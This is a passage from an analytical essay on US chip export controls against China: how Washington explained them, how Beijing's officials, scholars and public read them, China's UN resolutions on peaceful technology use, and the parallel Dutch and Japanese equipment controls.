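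However, the preamble also makes a much broader objection, that China's ability to produce such chips for itself would be "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The concern was chips that could go into weapons, but the same production line would supply hospitals and carmakers.

The law may explain some of the emphasis on weapons of mass destruction. The 2018 statute directs the government to control Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few similar matters. To stop an American engineer from servicing a memory-chip factory, BIS argued that the work could support such weapons. A Chinese lawyer could reasonably conclude that BIS would have cited those weapons whatever its main concern was.

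*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech at a technology summit on 16 September, gave a very different account. Sullivan said that Washington had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that in advanced logic and memory chips it "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said that the restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could be used to "impose costs on adversaries". He did not name China in either passage, and he was partly addressing Congress, which had yet to fund the increase in basic research that it had authorised that summer. But two weeks later, in a discussion at Brookings (2022), the White House official Tarun Chhabra presented the speech as the administration's overall approach to technology competition. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced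 Computing* (2022), written for its clients, described the new rules as "technology containment" and said that Sullivan's speech had previewed them.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then offered reassurance, as did Sullivan in April 2023. He said the United States was protecting its key technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few goods, and denied that this was a "technology blockade".

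| Date | Source | Words | Fit with the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2022 | Sullivan | "as large of a lead as possible" | Close: all of China, chipmaking tools included |
| 7 October 2022 | Text of the rule | "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development" | Partial: needs the further argument that military and civilian buyers are inseparable |
| 30 November 2022 | Raimondo | "not seeking the decoupling of our economy from that of China's" | Close: most trade continued |
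| 20 April 2023 | Yellen | not designed to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization" | Poor for the chip industry |
| 27 April 2023 | Sullivan | "a small yard and high fence" | Close for the range of goods, poor for the range of buyers |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS press release | "Impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem" | Close |

Raimondo's denial of decoupling was true. American trade in goods with China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, and the rule affected a small part of it. But a government can trade with a rival while containing its technology, so her denial did not address the suspicion that the rule had raised. Yellen's claim did address it, but hers is the hardest to reconcile with a rule that kept Chinese factories from upgrading their equipment. She was describing what officials intended, however, and they may have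 regretted the damage to civilian firms.

The controls also expanded. In December 2023 Raimondo warned that if chip designers worked around a limit to give China AI capability, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A year later, one of the two objectives BIS gave for its second extension of the controls was to impair China's domestic chip industry. By then the official purpose was hard to distinguish from the one Sullivan had stated in September 2022.

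### The case for covering the whole country

Concern about weapons alone could explain much of the October rule. BIS argued in the preamble that military–civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were bound for forbidden uses. A rule that depends on the seller knowing the end use fails if the seller cannot find out.

The record of narrower rules supports BIS on this point. After the 2015 listing, Intel could no longer sell its best processors to the National University of Defense Technology, but CSIS reports that the university kept building world-leading supercomputers with them by buying through shell companies. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, examined Chinese military purchasing records and identified 97 different AI chips, nearly all of them American designs and usually bought from intermediaries. CSIS interprets the October rule as Washington's response to military-civil fusion,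 reasoning that if Beijing erases the line between civilian and military buyers, only a ban covering both can work.

The difficulty with this defence is that an army that needs only a few hundred chips, to guide drones or simulate blasts, can smuggle them past a country-wide ban almost as easily as past a ban on named organisations. A country-wide ban works best against clusters of many thousands of chips, which in 2022 belonged mainly to commercial companies. The military justification therefore depends on a forecast that the most capable AI models will matter greatly in war, whoever trains them. Many American officials believed this, and the belief is defensible. But acting on it means holding back civilian AI, which Beijing would find very hard to distinguish from containment.

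On the same day it issued the chip rule, BIS changed the rules for its Unverified List, which names foreign companies that its officers have been unable to check. If a host government failed to arrange a check within 60 days, the company would go on the list, and after another 60 days BIS could begin moving it to the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese companies and removed nine that had met its requirements. *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022) reported that MOFCOM denounced the additions but welcomed the removals as a sign that both sides could find a solution. Checks then went ahead with MOFCOM's help, and in December BIS removed 25 more Chinese companies.

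Even during a bitter dispute, Beijing cooperated with American inspectors when doing so brought a clear reward. BIS made no comparable offer on advanced chips. A civilian company that passed every inspection still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted an A100. BIS could reply that an inspection cannot show what a data centre will compute months later, and in 2022 it had no reliable way to monitor one remotely. But a government concerned only with military use would have had good reason to try offering a few buyers chips in return for inspections.

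### How Beijing read it

Chinese officials dismissed the military reason without discussing it in detail. On 8 October Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the United States was abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" and preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. China's Ministry of Commerce called the new controls "a typical practice of technological bullying". On 14 October Mao criticised the "overstretching of the national security concept" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). State media were blunter, and *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony* (Ma, 2022), in the state newspaper China Daily, cited officials and experts who saw the rule as part of a "systematic push to contain China's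 rise in technology".

Sullivan's sentence about the lead would have been strong evidence for that charge, but Chinese spokespeople seem to have made little use of it that month. On 13 October, an AFP reporter read Mao a similar American line about keeping an "enduring competitive edge" over China, and she replied by criticising the "Cold War zero-sum mentality", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. She quoted no American official in her answer of 14 October. Chinese specialists did follow the argument closely. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing circulated a full translation of a November speech by Matthew Axelrod, the BIS official in charge of enforcement, under the title *在国际事务学会2022年秋季高级会议上的讲话* (2022). In the speech, Axelrod cited Sullivan on America's scientific advantage.

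Chinese leaders preferred to quote American reassurances. According to the Chinese account of Xi Jinping's meeting with Biden in Bali on 14 November 2022, Biden said that the United States did not intend to decouple from China, halt its economic development or contain it. Chinese diplomats kept asking Washington to honour those words in the following years. Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence" also became a Chinese talking point, and in November 2024 Xi told Biden in Lima that such a policy was unworthy of a major country. The reassurances were weak evidence of American intentions, but Chinese officials could judge each new control against them.

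China challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of stretching national security to cover trade protectionism, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). Hürriyet Daily News' *China launches WTO dispute over US chip sanctions* reported that the ministry also urged Washington to "give up zero-sum thinking". Trade law makes an exception for security but not for protectionism, so MOFCOM had a motive to allege protectionism whether or not it believed it. Washington replied that the WTO should not judge questions of national security. The WTO's annual report listed the case as still in consultations at the end of the year.

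Xi made his best-known accusation on 6 March 2023, when he told delegates from private business that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned that guardrails could not prevent a crash if Washington kept speeding down the wrong path. Both men were talking about American policy as a whole. In the preceding eight months, Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan as Speaker of the House, the Japanese and Dutch governments had agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment, and an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon. Xi also wanted private companies to support his plans for Chinese technology, much as Brezhnev wanted patience from his generals when he described an American economic offensive in 1982. Xi's words are good evidence that containment was by then China's official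 explanation of American policy, but they do not establish that the chip rule or Sullivan's speech persuaded him of it.

Later reassurances had no visible effect on MOFCOM. Yellen and Sullivan gave their speeches in April 2023, between the original rule and its first extension. When BIS announced that extension in October, Raimondo said she was not trying to harm China's economy. MOFCOM again expressed firm opposition and asked Washington to remove the controls, according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023).

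### The Micron decision and the talks that continued

China retaliated slowly. Its internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023, almost six months after the rule. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron's products had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron warned that it could lose a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

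The regulator cited cybersecurity risks and did not mention export controls, so outsiders have to guess at its motive, as Beijing had to guess at Washington's. The review opened on the day Japan announced its own restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The decision came on the last day of the G7 summit in Hiroshima, where leaders had criticised economic coercion. Beijing may have been responding to the October rule, Japan's restrictions, the G7's criticism or all three.

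Micron was also a convenient target, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese companies sold similar memory. Nothing made in China could then replace Nvidia's chips, and Beijing took no formal action against Nvidia until December 2024. China thus seems to have chosen its target based on which products it could do without. In the summer of 2023, after more American and allied measures, China imposed export controls on gallium and germanium.

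The two governments continued to meet after the rule was issued. Xi and Biden met in Bali five weeks later and told their senior officials to resume regular talks. The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 did more immediate damage to diplomacy, because Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing over it. In November 2023, a month after BIS announced the first extension of the controls, the two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI.

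### Whether Beijing had already chosen self-reliance

There is strong evidence that China's leaders had settled on self-reliance before October 2022, in which case a better explanation of the rule could not have changed much. Beijing had made semiconductors a national priority in 2014, and in 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. In 2018 Washington temporarily cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American parts, bringing it close to collapse, and restrictions on Huawei followed. On 6 September 2022, ten days before Sullivan's speech, a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi approved a "whole-nation" system for mobilising state and private resources behind core technologies.

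Chinese companies were already making advanced chips and buying equipment heavily before the October rule. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was making chips at 7 nanometres, finer than the rule's limit. CSIS observed that China had been buying chipmaking equipment far faster than the market seemed to need, apparently to stockpile it before access was cut off. China's foreign ministry was also already accusing Washington of technological hegemony at the end of August, when Washington ordered Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. This was two weeks before Sullivan spoke of the largest possible lead, when Washington had given only a military reason for the restrictions.

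Washington's stated reasons can therefore make little difference. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a rival government already 80 percent sure that the aim is containment becomes more than 90 percent sure after a broad rule, whether Washington denies that aim or admits it. The rival would build its own chip industry in either case.

China's chip spending gives a rougher test of the controls' effect. The Chinese government's main investment fund for the chip industry raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. Had the fund grown by the same proportion in its third round as in its second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan in 2024. The excess of roughly 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion, is one estimate of what the controls added. It is a weak estimate because it rests on three numbers and the 2019 round had already followed the restrictions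 on ZTE and Huawei. The money also came slowly. Reuters reported in December 2022 that Beijing was preparing more than a trillion yuan of support, but Bloomberg reported a few weeks later that officials were reconsidering such spending because of the cost of the pandemic.

The argument that China sought self-reliance before the controls is weaker for companies than for the state. For years Chinese firms had ignored much of what Beijing wanted. Production in China met only about 17 percent of the country's demand for chips in 2021, according to the research firm IC Insights, against an official goal of 70 percent by 2025. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia held about 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. The controls gave companies that had found domestic chips inferior a reason to buy them, which helped Beijing's policy more than many of its subsidies had. But those companies were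 responding to the loss of supply, and would have had to look for substitutes whatever reason Washington gave.

The December 2024 extension of the controls comes closest to showing that the stated reason affected China's response. BIS said openly that it wanted to impair China's chip industry, and the next day MOFCOM banned exports of several minerals to the United States, a much faster and harsher response than in 2022. But BIS had also listed 140 organisations at once, and new Chinese regulations on dual-use exports had come into force two days before the ban. In October 2022 MOFCOM had not yet used such controls against the United States, so it may have responded faster in 2024 because it was better equipped to do so.

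## How Chinese scholars and arms-control diplomats explain the controls

Chinese scholars have examined American motives at more length than the spokesmen who dismissed the October 2022 rule. The scholars disagree more about what China should do than about what Washington wants. China's diplomats have taken the complaint about the controls to the United Nations, where they treat access to technology as a disarmament question.

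### What the scholars think Washington wants

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, attributes the U.S.-China rivalry to the distribution of power. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020), he argued that digital technology had become the main source of wealth and therefore the main object of competition between the two strongest countries. If he is right, the reason an American official gives for a particular chip rule hardly matters, because any leading state would try to keep its lead.

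The economist Justin Yifu Lin of Peking University also thinks Washington wants to preserve its position, but he has predicted for years that American hostility will fade once China's income per person reaches half the American level, perhaps around the middle of the century. He reasons that the richest parts of China, with some 400 million people, would by then match the United States in income and technology, leaving Washington little to withhold. His main evidence is that American technology companies need Chinese sales to pay for their research, so he expects them to resist the politicians. That prediction has held up only partly, since Nvidia lobbied against the controls but BIS still tightened them in 2023 and 2024.

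Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese specialist on the United States and also at Peking University, puts more weight on fear. In *The Plot Against China?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021), he reported that Chinese officials see American efforts to change their political system as the gravest threat to the country. He suggested an understanding in which Washington would respect the Communist Party's rule at home and Beijing would not undermine American leadership abroad. Rewording a chip rule could not replace that political assurance. He sounded less hopeful in 2024, when he wrote with Hu Ran and Zhao Jianwei that Chinese strategists had few illusions about American policy changing over the next decade, whoever won that year's election.

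An argument by Li Bin, a physicist and arms-control specialist at Tsinghua, best explains why a sincere military reason for the controls might not reassure Chinese experts. In a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), he argued that American experts usually ask which adversary threatens them and with what weapons, while Chinese experts worry about a wider set of challenges, including falling behind in technology. A common Chinese saying is that backward countries get beaten. Someone who thinks this way will see a control that keeps Chinese technology a few years behind as a security threat, even if the official who wrote it cared only about missiles. Li wrote before the chip controls, so applying his argument to them is an inference.

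Few scholars at Chinese institutions, if any, have publicly accepted the American military reason for the controls as both sincere and sufficient, but Chinese official texts give it some support. Nine days after BIS issued the October rule, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's national congress that the armed forces should speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded a security centre at Tsinghua, has treated the military danger of AI as real and shared. In a 2020 article with the retired American general John Allen, she called for the two countries to agree on limits for AI weapons, including targets that such weapons should never attack.

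Liu and Lee make a narrower, legal argument. They contend that commercial or dual-use chips and AI models fall outside the security exception in the main treaty on trade in goods. That exception covers nuclear materials, arms, wartime emergencies, and goods sold "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. Washington could argue that chips reaching the Chinese armed forces through intermediaries are an indirect supply, and the purchasing records CSET found are consistent with that. It would have more trouble using the clause to justify refusing chips to an online retailer.

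### What they advise

Chinese experts differ more in what they recommend than in how they explain the controls. Luo Junwei and Li Shushen, two physicists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in the academy's *Bulletin* in early 2023 that China should invest in basic semiconductor research and build up patents that foreign companies would need. Their plan goes beyond self-reliance because the patents would give China a means of retaliation. Wei Shaojun, a chip engineer at Tsinghua who advises the government, urged Asian countries in September 2025 to stop relying on Nvidia's processors for AI.

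In a 2022 article in the *Journal of International Security Studies*, a Chinese publication, Jia Qingguo of Peking University argued that a country that pursues absolute security raises its costs and ends up less secure, citing the Soviet Union as an example. He was writing about national security policy in general, before the October rule, but his warning applies to both proposals and counts against unlimited spending on domestic chips.

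Lin and Wang both recommend patience. Lin would have China keep trading with everyone who is willing, reasoning that American companies and other rich countries will not give up the Chinese market, while Wang would seek a political settlement. Neither advises China to make arms control conditional on access to chips.

### Writing for Chinese and foreign readers

Chinese scholars often discuss their country's weaknesses more frankly in Chinese than in English. In January 2022, Wang's institute at Peking University published a Chinese-language report comparing the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace. The researchers concluded that technological decoupling would hurt both countries and probably hurt China more. The report disappeared from the institute's website within days. Wang's articles for American readers focus on how each side misreads the other and what each could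 offer.

The vocabulary also differs by language. English-language statements mostly complain of "containment" or "hegemony", which are claims about American intentions. The everyday Chinese phrase is *ka bozi*, to grip someone by the neck, which describes the effect on the target, not the motive. In 2018 the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran 35 articles on *ka bozi* technologies that China had to import. *Chokepoints* (2022), Ben Murphy's analysis of the series for CSET, found that the articles often blamed problems within China, such as poor links between research and industry. These writers wanted domestic production for reasons that no American reassurance would have removed.

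Chinese specialists already knew "small yard, high fence" as the name of an American plan to compete when Jake Sullivan used the phrase in April 2023 to show how limited the controls were. In the spring of 2022, Huang Rihan and Gao Enze had published an article in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review* whose title called it the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition.

### What surveys of the Chinese public add

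Opinion surveys suggest that belief in containment is widespread. *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found that respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, yet still supported economic and trade cooperation. The center's survey the year before found the same suspicion, with respondents directing their hostility at the American government, not ordinary Americans. Another poll, reported in OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025), found that only 17 percent saw the United States as a friend of China and that a majority considered American economic competition a major threat.

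People who suspect containment do not necessarily want to break off trade. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 61 percent of respondents favoured combining cooperation with containment in policy towards Washington. It also found that tension over tariffs and export controls had noticeably affected Chinese views of the United States.

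The most useful survey for predicting retaliation is China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (March 2026). Respondents said they would support retaliation against new American tariffs or export sanctions even if it harmed China's economy. They preferred restricting rare-earth exports, which had worked for China in 2025. Even in response to American chip sanctions, they ranked rare-earth limits above investment in China's own chip industry. The public thus leaned towards escalation, while most of the experts advised hedging. Public support gives Beijing room to retaliate, but the survey cannot show that it pushes Beijing to do so.

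Better American explanations may do little to change these views. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* found that many Chinese internet users think Western countries fear China's rise and want to contain it. It also concluded that foreign criticism based on values was unlikely to improve or worsen these users' views of the relationship. Criticizing China's human rights record differs from giving a reason for a chip rule, although BIS did both in its 2022 preamble.

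Respondents in all of these surveys may have hesitated to give unwelcome answers. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs warns of self-censorship, a closed media environment and the difficulty of drawing a representative sample. It also notes that repeated surveys by other organisations have found similar patterns. Repeating surveys helps with sampling error but not with self-censorship, which would bias every survey in the same direction.

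Political scientists can measure self-censorship with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer. Robinson and Tannenberg used this method in 2019 and found that Chinese respondents overstated their support for the government by as much as 25 percentage points. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on the chip controls, which could show how many people privately think Washington's concern about the Chinese armed forces is genuine.

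### The resolution on peaceful uses

China's arms-control diplomats were criticizing export controls before the main chip controls existed. In late 2021 China proposed a resolution at the United Nations that Huang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, described as its first ever on arms control. China's representative used the occasion to complain that export controls were being abused. Another Chinese grievance at the time was the announcement a few weeks earlier that Australia would acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions.

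The UN General Assembly adopted a second version on 7 December 2022, two months after the chip rule. China put forward a third in 2024 and a fourth in 2026. These resolutions are not binding. By bringing the text to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, China made technology exports part of the debate on weapons.

The 2024 text, printed in the UN General Assembly's committee report, does not mention chips, AI or the United States. It starts from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and recognises "the inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Its most contested paragraph notes with concern "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", especially to developing countries. It objects in particular to unilateral coercive measures that violate international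 law and to attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. The operative part urges states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", encourages further dialogue, and suggests that governments might write guiding principles.

Much of this language comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members have a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. In return, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. China's text extends the right to technology in general, where no comparable promise or inspection exists. It says that states should not abuse the right for proliferation purposes, but it proposes no way to check whether they have.

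The operative paragraph is also weaker than it looks. No arms-control treaty obliges the United States to sell advanced chips, so the only "obligations undertaken" that could easily apply are trade rules, which China was already invoking at the World Trade Organization. An American lawyer could accept the paragraph and keep every chip control, but the United States voted against it.

### How governments voted and why

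The committee voted separately on two paragraphs before it voted on the whole text in November 2024. The table's 2021 figures come from the full assembly, so the rise in support since then is only approximate.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, assembly, whole text | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2024, committee, paragraph on undue restrictions | 87 | 53 | 22 |
| 2024, committee, paragraph on further dialogue | 94 | 53 | 17 |
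| 2024, committee, whole text | 102 | 53 | 25 |

China gained support from governments that had been absent or neutral, but the opposition did not shrink. It still included the United States and nearly all its allies, among them Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies the chip controls depend on. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph that criticises export restrictions. Singapore and the Emirates buy or handle large numbers of American AI chips, so both had reason to avoid offending Washington. India voted against both paragraphs that were put to separate votes, then abstained on the whole resolution.

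Opponents disputed the facts as well as the wording. The United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* summarises the 2022 debate. The Czech representative, speaking for the European Union, said the draft set peaceful uses against export controls that support non-proliferation, and that a report by the UN Secretary-General had found no evidence of "excessive or undue" controls. Iran's representative said American measures hampered development in the countries they targeted, and Pakistan's said discriminatory exceptions made for political reasons undermined legitimate controls. Two years later an adviser at New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade said her country had voted no because the text would weaken the regimes through which governments screen sensitive exports. She denied that undue restrictions existed, and said New Zealand had seen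 no evidence that abolishing the regimes would help development.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered such objections in an October 2024 working paper, which said the same report by the Secretary-General contained many specific examples of undue restrictions. Both readings can be correct if the examples came from complaining governments and the Secretary-General did not rule on them. That fits the resolution, which describes the report as containing the views of member states.

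The ministry also described the American defence, which it attributed to "a certain country", that export controls apply to less than one percent of world trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. Chinese officials replied that the one percent consists of the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries. Even if both American figures are accurate, they are no better evidence of motive than Raimondo's denial of decoupling. The refusal rate also understates the effect of the controls, because exporters who expect a refusal may not apply.

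In the working paper, Chinese diplomats also accepted that governments have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods "as necessary", so they did not contest military end use as a reason in principle. They asked the groups of governments that coordinate export controls to explain "the necessity and rationality" of tightening the controls. They pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom, as a model. Its members say they will not direct it against any state or impede genuine civilian transactions. A country-wide presumption of denial is hard to defend by that standard. The ministry warned that rebuilding CoCom would lead the existing arrangements to "a dead end".

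Less than a month after the committee voted for China's text in 2024, MOFCOM banned exports to the United States of several minerals, many of which have peaceful uses. The ban weakened China's case, even if Chinese officials could call it a lawful countermeasure, because a general right to peaceful exchange has little force if the government that promotes it suspends it in a dispute.

### The white paper and the "iron curtain"

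The government repeated its position in November 2025 in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its first on the subject in twenty years. One chapter covers non-proliferation and the peaceful use of science and technology, and another covers outer space, cyberspace and AI. Beijing maintained that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should make the first deep cuts. The paper came out within weeks of a trade truce in which Washington suspended one of its chip-related rules. Beijing therefore did not soften its diplomatic complaint when the restrictions briefly eased. It might have done so if it had been responding to a particular American measure.

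Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, again discussed the peaceful use of technology alongside arms control in October 2026. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), he told the First Committee that the peaceful use of technology was an inalienable right. He also accused the United States of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", in remarks about its nuclear alliances. He gave four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He asked countries not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority and warned against an arms race. In that account, he did not make Chinese participation in any agreement depend on the lifting of chip controls.

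The committee approved the new version of the resolution at the end of October. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said it urged states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The assembly adopted it in early December, two weeks after the American rule on rented computing took effect. On 4 December, her colleague Guo Jiakun said it had passed by a large margin, without giving figures, Xinhua reported. Without naming any country, he mentioned the rapid development of AI and the widening gap between rich and poor countries, and said that abusing export controls to build a "technological iron curtain" (科技铁幕) had no popular support.

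Guo's Cold War phrase suits an audience of developing countries, most of which stayed out of that conflict. It also reverses the history a little. Western governments used "iron curtain" for the barrier the Soviet Union built around its own bloc, while the embargo the phrase brings to mind was a Western one, run through CoCom.

### Conviction, bargaining and censorship

Some American critics think China's arms-control diplomacy is simply a tactic. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants limits on AI because it is behind in models and hardware, would gain if others slowed down, and intends to cheat. They compare sharing technology for peaceful purposes to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, from which some equipment and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. They advise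 Washington to deny advanced AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible.

The argument about incentives is reasonable, because the weaker competitor usually has more to gain from a limit. Gorbachev wanted limits in 1986 partly for that reason, and the treaty he signed still led to the destruction of the missiles. The claim that Beijing intends to cheat depends on analogies with Weimar and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and on China's record in trade agreements. The Atoms for Peace comparison is a stronger objection to China's resolution, which would open access without inspections.

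Dodge and Hochberg's American proposal to deny AI to China as broadly as possible is the kind of evidence Chinese writers cite to argue that the United States seeks to contain China. But Dodge and Hochberg are outside government, and they complain that the Trump administration's own AI plan mentions China only twice. A Chinese analyst who quoted them as stating US policy would be making the same mistake as Americans who treat a retired Chinese officer's article as official policy.

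Beijing's position is probably both sincere and useful to it. The suspicion of American motives appears in texts for domestic readers and in surveys as well as at the United Nations, and Chinese officials were spending money because of it long before 2022. The resolution is also meant to win votes from countries with their own complaints about export controls, and a vague text that names nobody does that better than a precise one about Nvidia. Beijing would give up little through the resolution even if its accusation of containment were insincere. A Chinese offer to let inspectors into civilian data centres in return for chips would be much better evidence that Beijing wants only peaceful use. Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly proposed such a trade.

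Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, argues in *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion* (2024) that Chinese leaders hope a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise, and that no detailed plan for using the weapons drives the build-up. If he is right, the belief that Washington wants to contain China makes Beijing less willing to limit its nuclear forces. The chip controls could have strengthened that belief only after the build-up was under way, since satellite images showed China building hundreds of new missile silos in 2021. When Beijing suspended nuclear consultations with Washington in July 2024, it blamed US arms sales to Taiwan.

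Censorship makes Chinese scholars' apparent agreement about American motives hard to interpret. Even if a third of Chinese specialists privately thought the stated military reason for the controls was mostly sincere, few would publish that view, because it would seem to excuse an American restriction, and the published literature would look much as it does now. Scholars at military institutes face tighter publishing rules, yet their private assessments would be the most useful, because they know what the armed forces want the chips for. Censors or cautious administrators have also suppressed a finding about Chinese weakness by removing the Peking University report. Foreign readers may therefore underestimate how many Chinese experts think the controls hurt and how many believe the stated reasons for them.

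## Dutch, Japanese and Chinese controls that officially target no country

Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have asked governments not to direct export controls against particular states. On paper, the Netherlands and Japan met that standard in 2023, when they restricted sales of chipmaking equipment without naming China. China then used almost the same wording for its own controls on metals that chipmakers and arms makers need. Because all three governments used roughly the same wording, it is easier to tell whether a rival responds to the wording or to the government using it.

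### The ministers' explanations

The Dutch and Japanese rules both followed an understanding with Washington. Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, reported in late January 2023 that Dutch and Japanese officials had agreed to bar some sales of their most advanced machines to China. None of the governments announced the agreement. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* attributes their silence to a hope that China would be less likely to retaliate.

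On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that new controls were coming. Her letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), does not mention China. It gives three goals for Dutch controls on chip technology: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons of mass destruction, avoiding unwanted long-term dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Officials would weigh every licence application against these goals, taking account of the buyer and the country of destination, so they could treat countries very differently under a rule that named none.

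The rule published on 30 June no longer gave leadership as a goal. In the explanatory note to the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), officials wrote that advanced chips could make a crucial contribution to weapons systems, so they needed to check the buyer and the intended use beforehand. They also mentioned other long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, without describing them. EU law probably explains the change, because it lets a member state add its own export controls for public security or human rights but not to protect a commercial lead. The Government of the Netherlands' press release *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) described the step as "country-neutral".

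On 31 March, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced licence requirements for exporting 23 types of equipment to any destination. The only reason he gave was to keep advanced chips from military use. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), when a reporter pointed out that Washington had named China, Nishimura replied that "we do not have any particular country in mind" and denied that Japan was following the American rule. When another reporter noted that China bought about 30 percent of Japan's exports of such equipment, he answered that the measure was "not an export ban but a control" and that officials would approve sales that carried no military risk.

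### How closely the rules matched American aims

CSIS inferred that Washington wanted the talks to keep Dutch and Japanese firms from selling China replacements for the American tools it could no longer buy, and to end those firms' sales of advanced lithography machines to China.

The Dutch rule requires a licence to export any lithography machine that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. Officials calculate the smallest feature size as a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. The best immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through water, reach about 36 nanometres, while the best dry ones reach about 52, so the threshold falls between them. A US government commission had recommended in 2021 that the allies deny China immersion machines.

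Dutch controls did not fully match American ones. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish state-funded research centre OSW, points out that Chinese factories could still buy an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di. DutchNews.nl (2023) cited a Reuters report that Washington wanted to go further and ban all exports to six large Chinese chip factories. Washington extended its own controls to some sales of the older machines in October 2023, and The Hague required Dutch licences for them a year later. In the Dutch government's announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever cited "reasons of security". The extension brought Dutch policy closer to American policy, but it also returned decisions about a Dutch company's sales to Dutch officials.

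Japan's list of controlled equipment was longer in places than the American one, according to the trade newsletter WTTL, but its law was looser in other ways. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* notes that Japan did not control re-exports from third countries, work by Japanese engineers living abroad, or investment in foreign chip projects. Exporters could use a general licence for the United States, Taiwan and India, among others, but not for China. Nishimura could truthfully say that the rule covered all regions, even though selling to a Chinese buyer took more paperwork than selling to an Indian one.

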